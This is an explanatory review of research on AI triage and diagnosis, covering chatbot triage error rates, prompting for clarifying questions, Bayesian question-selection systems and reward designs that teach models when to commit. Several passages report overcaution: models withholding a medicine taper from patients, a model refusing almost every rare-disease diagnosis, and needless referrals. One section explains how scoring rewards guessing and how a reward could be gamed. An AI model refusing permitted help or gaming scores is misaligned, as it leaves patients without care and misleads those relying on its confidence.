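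The best-known test is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). It gave ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases and a similar scale. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews triage-tool studies, several of which followed real patients.

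| Test | Advice not urgent enough | Advice too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 52% of emergencies (33 of 64) | 65% of non-urgent cases (83 of 128) |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 5.5% of emergencies (23 of 415) | 61% of other cases (763 of 1,259) |
| Three chatbots (*Large language models for late-life depression*) | 10–22% of all cases | 8–11% of all cases |
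| Primary care tools (*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*) | 2–17% of all cases | 8–29% of all cases |

The 52% error rate for ChatGPT Health comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and an aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of those patients to the emergency department. Across all six conditions, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a reviewer for the journal also objected that the 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests, because changing a patient's race or sex hardly affected the advice.

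In one of the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health recognised a danger sign but still chose too low a level of urgency. It noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, "an early sign you're not ventilating well", yet recommended a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Similarly, in the 23 missed emergencies reported by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly but pointed to the absence of a classic sign such as active suicidal intent. They stated high confidence in all 23 answers. Both tests suggest that chatbots handle textbook emergencies better than ones in which the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

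Most of ChatGPT Health's needless referrals were for a scheduled visit to a doctor, and none were to the emergency department. It overstated the urgency of 95% of non-urgent cases that gave only symptoms and history, compared with 34% of those that included test results or vital signs, which people at home rarely have.

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompt did require a single-letter answer and rule out clarifying questions. To test how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six general models, though not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency cases behind the 52%, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50%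 when the team rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models reply in prose, and 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with one letter.

Every free reply counted as a "miss" recommended care the same day, and many also said when to go to hospital at once, even though these misses made the models seem less safe. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check. This advice was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a separate asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 prose replies.

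Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose replies made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or watch for, and 37% asked a question, according to a keyword search. If the chat may end after one reply, a conditional plan has an advantage over a question because the patient can follow it without writing back. However, the plan works only if the patient can do the check and understand the result.

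The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in actual use. The asthma case without test results is harder to attribute to the format, since most models recommended something less urgent than emergency care in every format. However, the doctor who audited the replies did not think immediate emergency care was the only defensible answer.

### Prompting a model to ask more

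BODHI, a prompting framework from a group led by MIT researchers, is designed to make models ask questions and admit uncertainty. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* explains that a model first assesses its certainty and then adjusts its reply. The team's website, *BODHI Framework*, shows four responses. A confident model proceeds in a routine case and stays alert to alternatives in a complex one. An uncertain model asks for clarification, or refers the case to a human expert if the stakes are high. Like the threshold rule, BODHI takes account of both uncertainty and stakes.

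In BODHI's own paper, Arslan and colleagues (2026, *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*) tested the framework on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench. With BODHI, the share of replies with appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The overall quality score rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

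These results don't show that the questions led to better diagnoses. HealthBench scores the model's next reply against doctors' criteria, and no patient answers the model's questions. Some criteria also reward asking for context, so the questions themselves could raise the score. GPT-4o-mini went from asking no questions to asking them in three quarters of its replies, yet its score barely changed, so more questions alone may do little to improve its replies. Maximin Lange, a co-author, acknowledges in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the team has tested the framework only on written cases.

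The paper also describes the improvement in quality for GPT-4.1-mini as 11.56 standard deviations. The gain was 16.6 points, so one standard deviation would be only 1.4 points. Scores for individual cases vary far more than that, so the figure almost certainly compares the gain with the variation between repeated runs. It shows that the gain is repeatable but gives little indication of how much a patient would benefit.

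More questions don't always help, as Kesmen and colleagues found when they made GPT-5.6 keep questioning patients with several diseases. A model that asks in 97% of replies may ask even when no answer could change its advice. Researchers could test this by writing the patient's answers in advance, letting the model ask its questions, and comparing its diagnoses and referrals before and after it gets the answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted answers the most important missing experiment in research on chatbot triage.

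### The cost of deferring too often

Needless referrals do the most harm where emergencies are rare. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of emergencies and sends 60% of everyone else to hospital. Count each needless referral as one unit of harm and each missed emergency as 20. In a group of 1,000 people with 130 emergencies, roughly the rate of acute coronary syndromes in Lund, missed emergencies would do 130 units of harm and needless referrals 522, a total of 652. Referring nobody would do 2,600 units of harm and referring everybody 870, so the chatbot is useful because it does less harm than either.

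Among 1,000 people at home, of whom only 10 have emergencies, the same chatbot causes a loss of 604, nearly all of it from needless referrals. Referring nobody would cause a loss of 200, so the chatbot's advice is now worse than none. It still recognises emergencies as well as before, so a developer who tests it only on emergency patients would not notice the problem.

Refusing to give information can also do harm. In *IatroBench*, the same model would give a doctor a schedule for gradually reducing a medicine but refuse it to a patient. When advice conflicted with safety training, models included the necessary steps 13.1 percentage points less often for laypeople than for doctors. The models evidently had the knowledge, so the refusals withheld only what patients could have got by wording the question as a doctor would.

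Sometimes a model refuses even to list possible diagnoses. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a test on RareBench, a collection of rare-disease cases, in which the model was given a patient's symptoms and asked for ten ranked diagnoses. It refused almost every time. Like the cases Claude Sonnet 4.6 left unanswered in MINT, these refusals keep the rate of wrong diagnoses low but give the patient nothing to act on.

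Better instructions may reduce needless referrals without causing more missed emergencies. Healthcare in Europe's *New LLM prompting strategy boosts AI accuracy in healthcare advice* describes a study in which prompts modelled on human intuition helped ChatGPT identify patients who could safely look after themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues prompted models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then assigned an acceptable level of urgency to 90.0% of cases, the best result in their paper, though from a single run. With the same prompt, both Claude models did slightly worse with extended reasoning than without it, mainly because they overestimated the urgency of cases that described only symptoms.

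## Systems that calculate disease probabilities outside the language model

The rules for referring a patient and for asking another question both use a probability for each disease. Language models often get these probabilities wrong or fail to act on them. One remedy is to have a separate program calculate the probabilities while the model handles the conversation. Computers made diagnoses with such programs long before chatbots existed.

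### Early diagnosis programs

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described diagnosis as a calculation with Bayes' theorem. *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools* explains that a computer could therefore, in principle, diagnose patients. By 1971 Leeds University had a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, according to *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*. Kesmen and colleagues say it outperformed senior surgeons when someone entered the signs and symptoms in a fixed format.

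INTERNIST-1, begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (Miller, 2010) reports that contributors spent two to four weeks reading about each disease and listed about 85 findings for it. They gave each finding one score for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. The full table of diseases and findings took about 50 person-years to compile.

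The program also took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes per case, partly because she had to describe her patient using a vocabulary of 5,000 findings with names like "abdomen pain right upper quadrant". Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed such ambitious designs for the poor uptake of diagnostic programs. INTERNIST-1's successor let doctors look up a few findings in seconds instead of submitting a whole case and waiting for a diagnosis.

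Some programs did help, including DXplain, which also dates from the 1980s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* reports that in a randomised trial of 87 family medicine residents, those who used DXplain were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

Data entry was only part of the reason the old diagnostic programs failed. Kesmen and colleagues argue that the programs reasoned well and failed because of data entry, which a language model can now do. But in a test by Berner and colleagues, cited in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, leading programs listed the correct diagnosis in only 52% to 71% of cases, and experts considered at most 37% of the suggestions reasonable. Doctors also saw little need for help. A DXplain developer told Proto (2015) about a study in which doctors got 6% of difficult cases right but rated their confidence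 at 6.4 out of 10.

### How MoBayes updates its probabilities

In MoBayes, built by Kesmen and colleagues, the language model turns the patient's words into findings and puts each question from a separate program into ordinary language. That program keeps a table with a starting probability for each disease and the probability of each finding in people who have that disease. The language model does not receive these probabilities.

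For its main tests, the team filled this table from DDXPlus, a public collection of about 1.3 million artificial patients. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) generated the patients from a medical database, each with one of 49 diseases that cause coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. The team used about a million of these records to estimate MoBayes's probabilities and kept others for testing.

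The language model also labels how clear each of the patient's answers is, and the program converts the label into a weight, c. A plain "yes" gets a weight of 1, and "I think so" gets 0.5. The program then updates every disease:

new probability ∝ old probability × [c × P(finding given disease) + (1 − c)]

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. With c = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and as c approaches 0 the answer's effect shrinks to zero.

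Suppose the man with chest pain has one of three diseases, and the program asks whether the pain spreads to his arm. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Disease | Before | Chance of arm pain | After "yes" | After "I think so" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 20% | 60% | 60% | 26.7% |
| Muscle strain | 50% | 10% | 25% | 45.8% |
| Acid reflux | 30% | 10% | 15% | 27.5% |

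For a clear "yes", the products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. They total 0.20, so the syndrome's probability is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. For "I think so", the factor in brackets is 0.8 for the syndrome and 0.55 for the other two, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.5. That is a large reduction if the patient hedged only out of politeness or caution.

### Choosing a question and deciding when to stop

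MoBayes asks whichever question should reduce its uncertainty the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H = −sum over diseases of p × log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one disease has a probability of 100%, and highest when all the diseases are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H now − sum over answers of P(answer) × H after that answer

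After the man's clear "yes", the probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%, and the entropy is 1.35 bits. The program could ask whether pressing on his chest hurts. If 80% of people with a strain and 10% of people with either of the other diseases would answer yes, the chance of a yes is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 27.5%. A yes would change the probabilities to 22%, 73% and 5%, with an entropy of 1.04 bits. A no would change them to 74%, 7% and 19%, with an entropy of 1.03 bits. The average entropy, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 1.04 bits, so the expected gain is 0.32 bits.

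MoBayes could instead ask whether the pain burns after meals. About this question, 80% of people with reflux and 10% of the others would say yes, which gives an expected gain of 0.22 bits. Asking about pressing on the chest has a larger expected gain, because a strain is more probable than reflux and there is more doubt to remove, so MoBayes would ask that question.

MoBayes asks at least twelve questions, then gives the most probable diagnosis once its probability reaches a threshold. If no disease has reached the threshold when the questions run out, MoBayes gives no diagnosis. A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer but safer diagnoses. In a test on 50 DDXPlus patients with GPT-5.4-nano as the language model, MoBayes diagnosed 64% of the patients at a threshold of 95%, and 88% of those diagnoses were right. At a threshold of 20%, it diagnosed 96% and was right 81% of the time.

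Kesmen and colleagues used a threshold of 20% for the main results with this model, because their score gives equal weight to committing to a diagnosis and to being right. A threshold that low does little to prevent premature closure, since the program can name a disease to which it assigns only a 20% probability. The minimum of twelve questions probably protects patients more. The program also seems overconfident, since only 28 of the 32 diagnoses with a probability of at least 95% were right, though that is a small sample.

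### Letting the language model judge what it knows

Most rival methods leave some of this work to the language model. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions into consultations that start with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the model either asks a question or chooses an answer. Prompting GPT-4 and other models of the time to ask questions lowered their accuracy by 11.3%, compared with answering at once from the same few facts. Much of the difficulty was in judging when to stop asking questions, since accuracy improved by 22.3% when the models rated their confidence before each decision, with techniques such as explaining the rating and averaging several attempts. Accuracy was still 10.3% below what they achieved with all the facts.

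Two other methods choose questions by information gain but take the probabilities from the language model. BED-LLM uses the model's predictions of diseases and answers, and Uncertainty of Thoughts builds a tree of yes-or-no questions and their possible consequences. MEDDxAgent divides a consultation among several copies of a model, one of which can look up medical articles.

Kesmen and colleagues tested several such methods with GPT-5.4-nano on 100 DDXPlus patients. MoBayes diagnosed 82% correctly. The best alternative, a prompt telling the model to state and update probabilities itself, got 60%. MEDDxAgent scored 45%, MediQ 43% and Uncertainty of Thoughts 28%. The comparison disadvantages some of these methods, because MediQ needs multiple-choice options and Uncertainty of Thoughts makes no progress when a patient answers "I don't know". More importantly, MoBayes had statistics from a million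 patients generated in the same way as the test patients, and the other methods did not.

### Using another population's prevalence

To use MoBayes at another hospital, staff would change its starting probabilities but not the language model. In Dar es Salaam, about 66% of the patients in the chest pain unit had an acute coronary syndrome. With that starting probability, and with strain and reflux sharing the remaining 34% in the same proportions as before, the man's clear "yes" raises the probability of the syndrome to 92%, instead of 60%. Anyone can inspect the starting probability that caused this difference, but not a prevalence that a language model has absorbed from its training text.

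The table's figures for how often each finding occurs in each disease may also need changing, because they can differ between hospitals. DDXPlus cannot show how much local prevalence helps, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues deliberately changed its disease frequencies. They raised the yearly rate of every rare disease to 10% and capped the most common ones at 100%, so that a few common illnesses wouldn't dominate the collection. Kesmen and colleagues, who describe these frequencies as realistic, found that starting probabilities specific to the patient's age and sex raised accuracy from 70% to 74%, a difference of two patients.

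### Choosing questions by the harm of a mistake

Information gain doesn't take into account how dangerous each disease is. Suppose the man has a 49% chance of a strain, a 47% chance of reflux and a 4% chance of an acute coronary syndrome. A good question for telling strain from reflux might gain about 0.5 bits. Even a perfect test for the syndrome would gain only 0.24 bits, because its probability is already low. MoBayes would therefore ask about strain and reflux, which are harmless, although checking for the syndrome matters far more to the man.

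Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, present a system called CaRDI that chooses questions by how much they should reduce the harm of the final answer. That answer is a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives, and its loss is

loss = λ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × omitted share

omitted share = (sum of severity × weight for diseases left off the list) / (the same sum for all diseases)

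Each disease's weight is its probability in the reference differential that DDXPlus supplies for the patient. Severe diseases have a severity of 2, other diseases have a severity of 1, and λ is 0.5. If the reference gives strain 50%, acute coronary syndrome 30% and reflux 20%, a list that leaves out acute coronary syndrome has an omitted share of 0.6 / 1.3, or 0.46. If the leading diagnosis is correct, the loss is 0.5 × 0.46, or 0.23. Leaving out reflux instead would give a loss of 0.08.

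During a consultation, CaRDI has no reference to compare against, so it estimates the loss from two sets of probabilities. It learns one set from patients' actual diseases and uses it to pick the leading diagnosis. It learns the other from the reference differentials and keeps on the list any disease whose probability in that set is above a cut-off, however unlikely it is to be the leading diagnosis. CaRDI looks at most two questions ahead and keeps asking while the expected fall in loss exceeds the penalty for the questions, which Zhou and colleagues set at 0.02 each.

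These estimates can be too low early in a consultation, when CaRDI has few answers. To correct them, Zhou and colleagues used conformal calibration, which adds a safety margin based on past errors. They took 441 other patients, asked them random questions, and recorded how far the actual loss exceeded the estimate after each one. They chose a margin large enough to cover 90% of these gaps and added it to later estimates. If the estimated loss after three questions is 0.10 and the margin is 0.08, CaRDI plans as though the loss were 0.18.

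For new patients who resemble the 441, the corrected estimate after a given number of questions will be at least as high as the loss at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee does not hold for each disease separately, so if one patient in twenty has a heart attack, the estimate could be too low for all of them. The guarantee also assumes a fixed number of questions, whereas CaRDI determines when to stop. In the test, the loss when it stopped exceeded the corrected estimate for 6.9% of patients, compared with 37.4% for the estimate without the margin.

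### CaRDI's long lists

On 490 DDXPlus patients, CaRDI's leading diagnosis was right about 96% of the time after an average of 3.6 questions. BED-LLM, the closest competing method, was right 87% of the time after an average of 4.0 questions. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of CaRDI that chose questions by entropy instead of clinical loss, with nothing else changed. Compared with entropy, choosing questions by clinical loss reduced the average loss by 21.5%, from 0.075 to 0.059, while accuracy stayed between 96% and 97%. The gain across whole consultations therefore came from better lists of possible diagnoses rather than better leading diagnoses.

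CaRDI's lists still left out at least one severe disease from the reference differential for about 30% of patients, compared with 39% when it chose questions by entropy. Counting severe diseases double contributed little to this improvement, since the figure was 30.7% with equal weights, a difference that could be due to chance.

CaRDI left out these diseases even though its lists contained an average of 15.2 of the 49 possible diseases. The loss does not penalize long lists, so a system could reduce the omitted share to zero by listing all 49. ACTMED, another competing system, listed an average of 3.8. When Zhou and colleagues cut both systems' lists to three diseases, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower than ACTMED's, because its leading diagnoses were better. A doctor who gets fifteen possible diagnoses for a cough has much the same problem as users of the programs that Berner tested.

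### How much the tests favour these systems

The 96% is weak evidence about language models, because CaRDI gives the language model's estimate a weight of 2% in its starting probabilities and, on DDXPlus, reads the answers to its questions directly from the patient's record. The rest of the system is mainly a statistical program trained on 100,000 records from the same collection as the test patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues had already reached 99% in 2022, after about seven questions, with a small system without a language model.

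DDXPlus also suits MoBayes and CaRDI because both assume that findings are independent when they multiply probabilities. Fansi Tchango and colleagues generated most findings in the dataset independently of one another, given the patient's disease, age and sex. In real patients, many findings occur together, such as ECG changes and a high troponin, so both systems would become too confident. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also ran each artificial patient through a commercial diagnosis program and discarded those whose disease was missing from the program's differential. This probably removed many patients with unusual symptoms, who are most at risk of premature closure.

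The commercial program ranked the true disease first for just over 70% of the remaining patients, even though it was given all their positive findings. For a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, it ranked unstable angina first at 26% and the collapsed lung last at 6%. A doctor who reviewed the case called her diagnosis atypical for her age, but possible. CaRDI probably beats this program after three or four questions because it has learned how DDXPlus generates patients, including how often rare diseases appear under its altered rates.

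Both systems also assume that the patient has exactly one disease and that it is in the table. If the man's disease is missing, its probability stays at zero whatever he answers, and the probabilities of the diseases in the table still add up to 100%. MoBayes can then abstain only if no disease in the table reaches the threshold. Tests on DDXPlus cannot reveal these failures, because all its patients have a single disease from the list.

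Even in MoBayes, where a language model takes part, data entry remains a weak point. The team examined 83 wrong diagnoses made with six language models. In 41, the program had received at least three findings that the patient did not have. Some of these false findings may have come from the model that played the patient, so real patients might cause fewer. MoBayes also ignores anything the patient volunteers in reply to a question about something else. If the man mentions his left arm while answering a question about meals, the program will not use it.

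### Probabilities taken from a language model

To address the objection that MoBayes wins only because it has statistics from the test collection, Kesmen and colleagues used the simulated patients described earlier, whose symptoms came from figures that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave for 18 diseases. The model that supplied the figures also filled in MoBayes's table. The results table shows the share of patients whose leading diagnosis was right.

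| System | GPT version | Gemini version |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 72% | 70% |
| MoBayes with a small model and the large model's table | 70% | 64% |
| Small model alone | 52% | 62% |

The paper concludes that MoBayes "still outperforms the standalone system", but by this measure it was slightly behind both large models. The results do show that a simple program using a table written by a large model can diagnose nearly as well as that model. GPT-5.4-nano gained 18 points from a table it did not help write. This could save money, since a consultation on DDXPlus cost about 1.4 cents with MoBayes and GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4 alone.

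The test doesn't show whether the table is medically correct, because the simulated patients came from the same model's estimates. If GPT-5.4 wrongly estimated that 90% of heart attacks cause arm pain, about 90% of its simulated heart attack patients would have arm pain, and the test would not detect the error. The team also drew each patient's findings independently, as MoBayes assumes.

Cases based on medical exam questions avoid this circularity. For these, GPT-5.4-nano wrote most of the table, and every disease started with the same probability. On the first 50 cases, MoBayes was right 76% of the time and GPT-5.4 alone 60%. On all 100 cases, MoBayes was right 70% of the time, no better than GPT-5.4-nano alone when told to reason step by step (71%). A version of MEDDxAgent got 80%. Calculating probabilities outside the language model therefore gave no clear advantage in accuracy when the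 program lacked statistics that matched the test cases.

The tables also transferred poorly between models. MoBayes's accuracy fell from 70% to 52% when it used GPT-5.4's table on Gemini's patients, and from 64% to 42% when it used Gemini's table on GPT-5.4's patients. When both models had listed a finding for a disease, their estimates of how often it occurs largely agreed (correlation 0.93). But the tables shared only 45 findings, out of 160 in one and 89 in the other, so MoBayes had to ignore about half of the information the other model's patients could give. A hospital adopting such a table would need to check for missing findings as well as wrong probabilities.

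## Training a model to wait and keep alternatives open

A separate program can keep a language model from diagnosing too early, but the program needs a table of diseases and findings, which most chatbots don't have. Developers could instead train the model to wait. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Whether a model learns to wait depends largely on how the reward for giving no diagnosis compares with the reward for a wrong one.

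### Why ordinary rewards favour guessing

The usual reward for a question with a known answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the man with chest pain has a 40% chance of a muscle strain, and no other cause is more likely. A model that names the strain scores 0.4 on average, while a model that says it can't tell yet scores 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than waiting. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models use this kind of scoring, so models learn to guess like students in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

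With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can lower the average score. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3 × (1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. More generally, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t, so a penalty of 9 sets the threshold at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

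Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers gives a model only one confidence threshold. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer at 76% confidence and abstain at 74%, and its reader can't tell a 76% answer from a 99% one. This is a problem in medicine, where the right threshold depends on the disease and on what the patient would do next.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule avoids the need to choose a threshold during training. The model states a probability along with its answer, and the rule gives the best average score when that probability equals the model's actual chance of being right. The Brier score is one such rule. If the actual chance is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

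p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. For example, the confidence score in *DDx-TRACE* rewards overconfidence.

If the Brier penalty is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by naming a disease that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevented this by adding the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer. A model that states its true chance p of being right then receives p² on average, so it does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating that chance accurately. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, would not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated accurately, would receive about −0.31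 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues found that their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

This reward still doesn't train a model to wait, because p² is never negative, so a guess always earns at least as much as abstaining. But the guess now comes with a probability that reflects the model's actual confidence, so a doctor or a separate rule can determine whether 40% is enough to act on.

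### Finding the turn at which to commit

Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model to decide when to commit to a diagnosis as well as which one to choose. The model follows a conversation between, for example, an ambulance crew and a patient, but never asks questions itself. After every two utterances it either writes DEFER or picks one diagnosis from a fixed list, and it keeps doing this after its first diagnosis.

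Each training conversation came with a final diagnosis but no indication of when a listener could first have known it. Training only on complete conversations doesn't teach a model when to commit to a diagnosis. One model trained this way committed whenever its confidence passed 50%. Its first diagnosis was right in 51.1% of simulated ambulance calls, while its diagnosis at the end of the call was right in 75.0%.

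Ge and colleagues therefore estimated the right turn for a diagnosis in each conversation. They first ruled out the opening, in which the speakers introduce themselves and the patient states the main complaint, because a correct diagnosis at that stage is usually a guess. They then trained a second model, the labeler, to diagnose from complete conversations, and had it make eight diagnoses at every turn after the opening. Their estimate is the first turn for which at least six of the eight diagnoses are correct at that turn and at every later one. If no turn qualifies, they use the last turn.

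The team retrained the labeler on the parts of the conversations after these turns and repeated the estimate. They accepted a new round only if accuracy on separate conversations didn't fall and the average turn moved earlier. For the ambulance calls, the average turn moved from 26.8% to 22.5% of the way through the conversation in three rounds, and the fourth round did not meet these conditions. The team then labeled every point before the final estimate DEFER and every point from there on with the diagnosis. The main model learned to imitate these labels before reinforcement learning began.

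Estimating a turn for each conversation worked better than using a fixed point. When the team labelled the first half of every conversation DEFER, only 26.7% of first diagnoses were right, largely because the model often never committed to a diagnosis.

However, the estimated turn shows when a model's diagnosis starts to match the known answer, which may be before the evidence has ruled out other diseases. The labeler also made its estimates on conversations it was trained on, so it may sometimes have relied on memorised text rather than the evidence of disease.

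### DoC's three rewards

Reinforcement learning then used three rewards to score whole conversations. The timeliness reward subtracts 1 for any diagnosis during the opening. After that, the penalty for a correct first diagnosis grows the later it comes, reaching 1 at the estimated turn and 2 at the end. The accuracy reward is 1 if the first diagnosis is right, −4.5 if it is wrong and −1.5 if the model never commits. The stability reward is an average over every point from the first diagnosis onwards, with 1 for a right diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one or a return to DEFER.

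The table adds them up for conversations in which the estimated turn comes before the end.

| What the model does | Timeliness | Accuracy | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis soon after the opening, kept | near 0 | 1 | 1 | near 2 |
| Right diagnosis at the estimated turn, kept | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right diagnosis during the opening, kept | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right diagnosis at the last point | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
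| No diagnosis at all | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Wrong diagnosis after the opening, kept | 0 | −4.5 | −1 | −5.5 |

The totals favour early commitment in two ways. First, a correct diagnosis before the estimated turn scores more than one at that turn, and a lucky guess during the opening scores as much as waiting for that turn. Second, at the last point, a model gains by naming a disease whenever its chance of being right is above about 36%, because silence carries a penalty of 3.5. That threshold is far below the 75% in the earlier example, although an ambulance crew may prefer a weak suggestion to none.

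### What DoC learned

The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which is very small by current standards. Ge and colleagues tested it on 60 transcripts of simulated ambulance calls (the EMSDialog test set) and 69 conversations from history-taking exams (MediTOD), with the names of the diagnoses masked. They also prompted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol to do the same task, without training them and with their thinking modes turned off. The table gives results in percent. "Later errors" is the average share of outputs, from the first diagnosis onwards, that failed to name the right disease.

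| Model | Ambulance calls: first diagnosis right | Ambulance calls: later errors | Exams: first diagnosis right | Exams: later errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompt only | 10.6 | 86.6 | 15.9 | 88.0 |
| DoC, imitation only | 74.4 | 22.5 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| DoC, all training | 76.7 | 16.4 | 51.2 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8 | 17.9 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0 | 18.1 | 48.8 | 53.9 |

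It is impressive that a model this small came close to two frontier models, though it had trained for this task and they had not. Claude's lead on the ambulance calls was about four conversations. Most of DoC's first-diagnosis accuracy came from imitating the labels, and the three rewards mainly reduced later errors. In a single-run comparison, removing the stability reward raised those errors from 18.7% to 24.2%, while removing the timeliness reward delayed the first correct diagnosis.

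The team also checked whether DoC waited when it should have. In one run, they forced it to name a disease at each of the 3,524 decision points in the ambulance calls. Where the forced diagnosis was wrong, DoC had deferred only 34.7% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Claude and 22.9% for GPT-6 Sol. Reinforcement learning cut unnecessary deferrals from 136 to 104, but it hardly changed the number of times DoC committed when it should have waited, which went from 950 to 948. The rewards therefore mostly taught the model to stop waiting when it already had the answer, which does little to prevent premature closure.

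A clinician with emergency training diagnosed the same 60 calls step by step. The clinician's first diagnosis was right less often than DoC's in that run (68.3% vs. 75.0%), but the final diagnosis was right more often (90.0% vs. 80.0%). The clinician then reviewed DoC's outputs with the answers visible and rated 35 of the 60 sequences helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful.

One of DoC's harmful outputs gave the correct diagnosis. A patient said he was burning up and shivering, and a responder said he looked sunburnt and asked how long he had been outside. DoC named heat stroke before the patient answered. The clinician objected that an infection could cause the same symptoms. DoC's accuracy reward counts this as a success, although it is premature closure. In another call, DoC kept deferring a diagnosis until the call ended, even after the crew had measured a blood sugar of 52 and given the patient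 glucose.

These results come from one clinician and two small test sets, and each conversation has a single correct diagnosis. DoC also relies on other people to ask the right questions, so a chatbot would have to learn to ask them before it could use DoC.

### Rewards for gathering evidence

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to investigate by having it imitate two stronger models. They turned 2,896 published case reports into exercises in which a model starts with the history and examination and orders tests over several turns. The stronger models worked through the exercises, listing a differential at each turn, naming the main uncertainty and choosing tests to resolve it. The team then filtered this work using networks that link related diseases and tests. One filter cut off the end of an investigation if the leading diagnosis had moved further from the true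 disease than the first guess. The other removed turns whose tests had little connection to the next changes in the differential.

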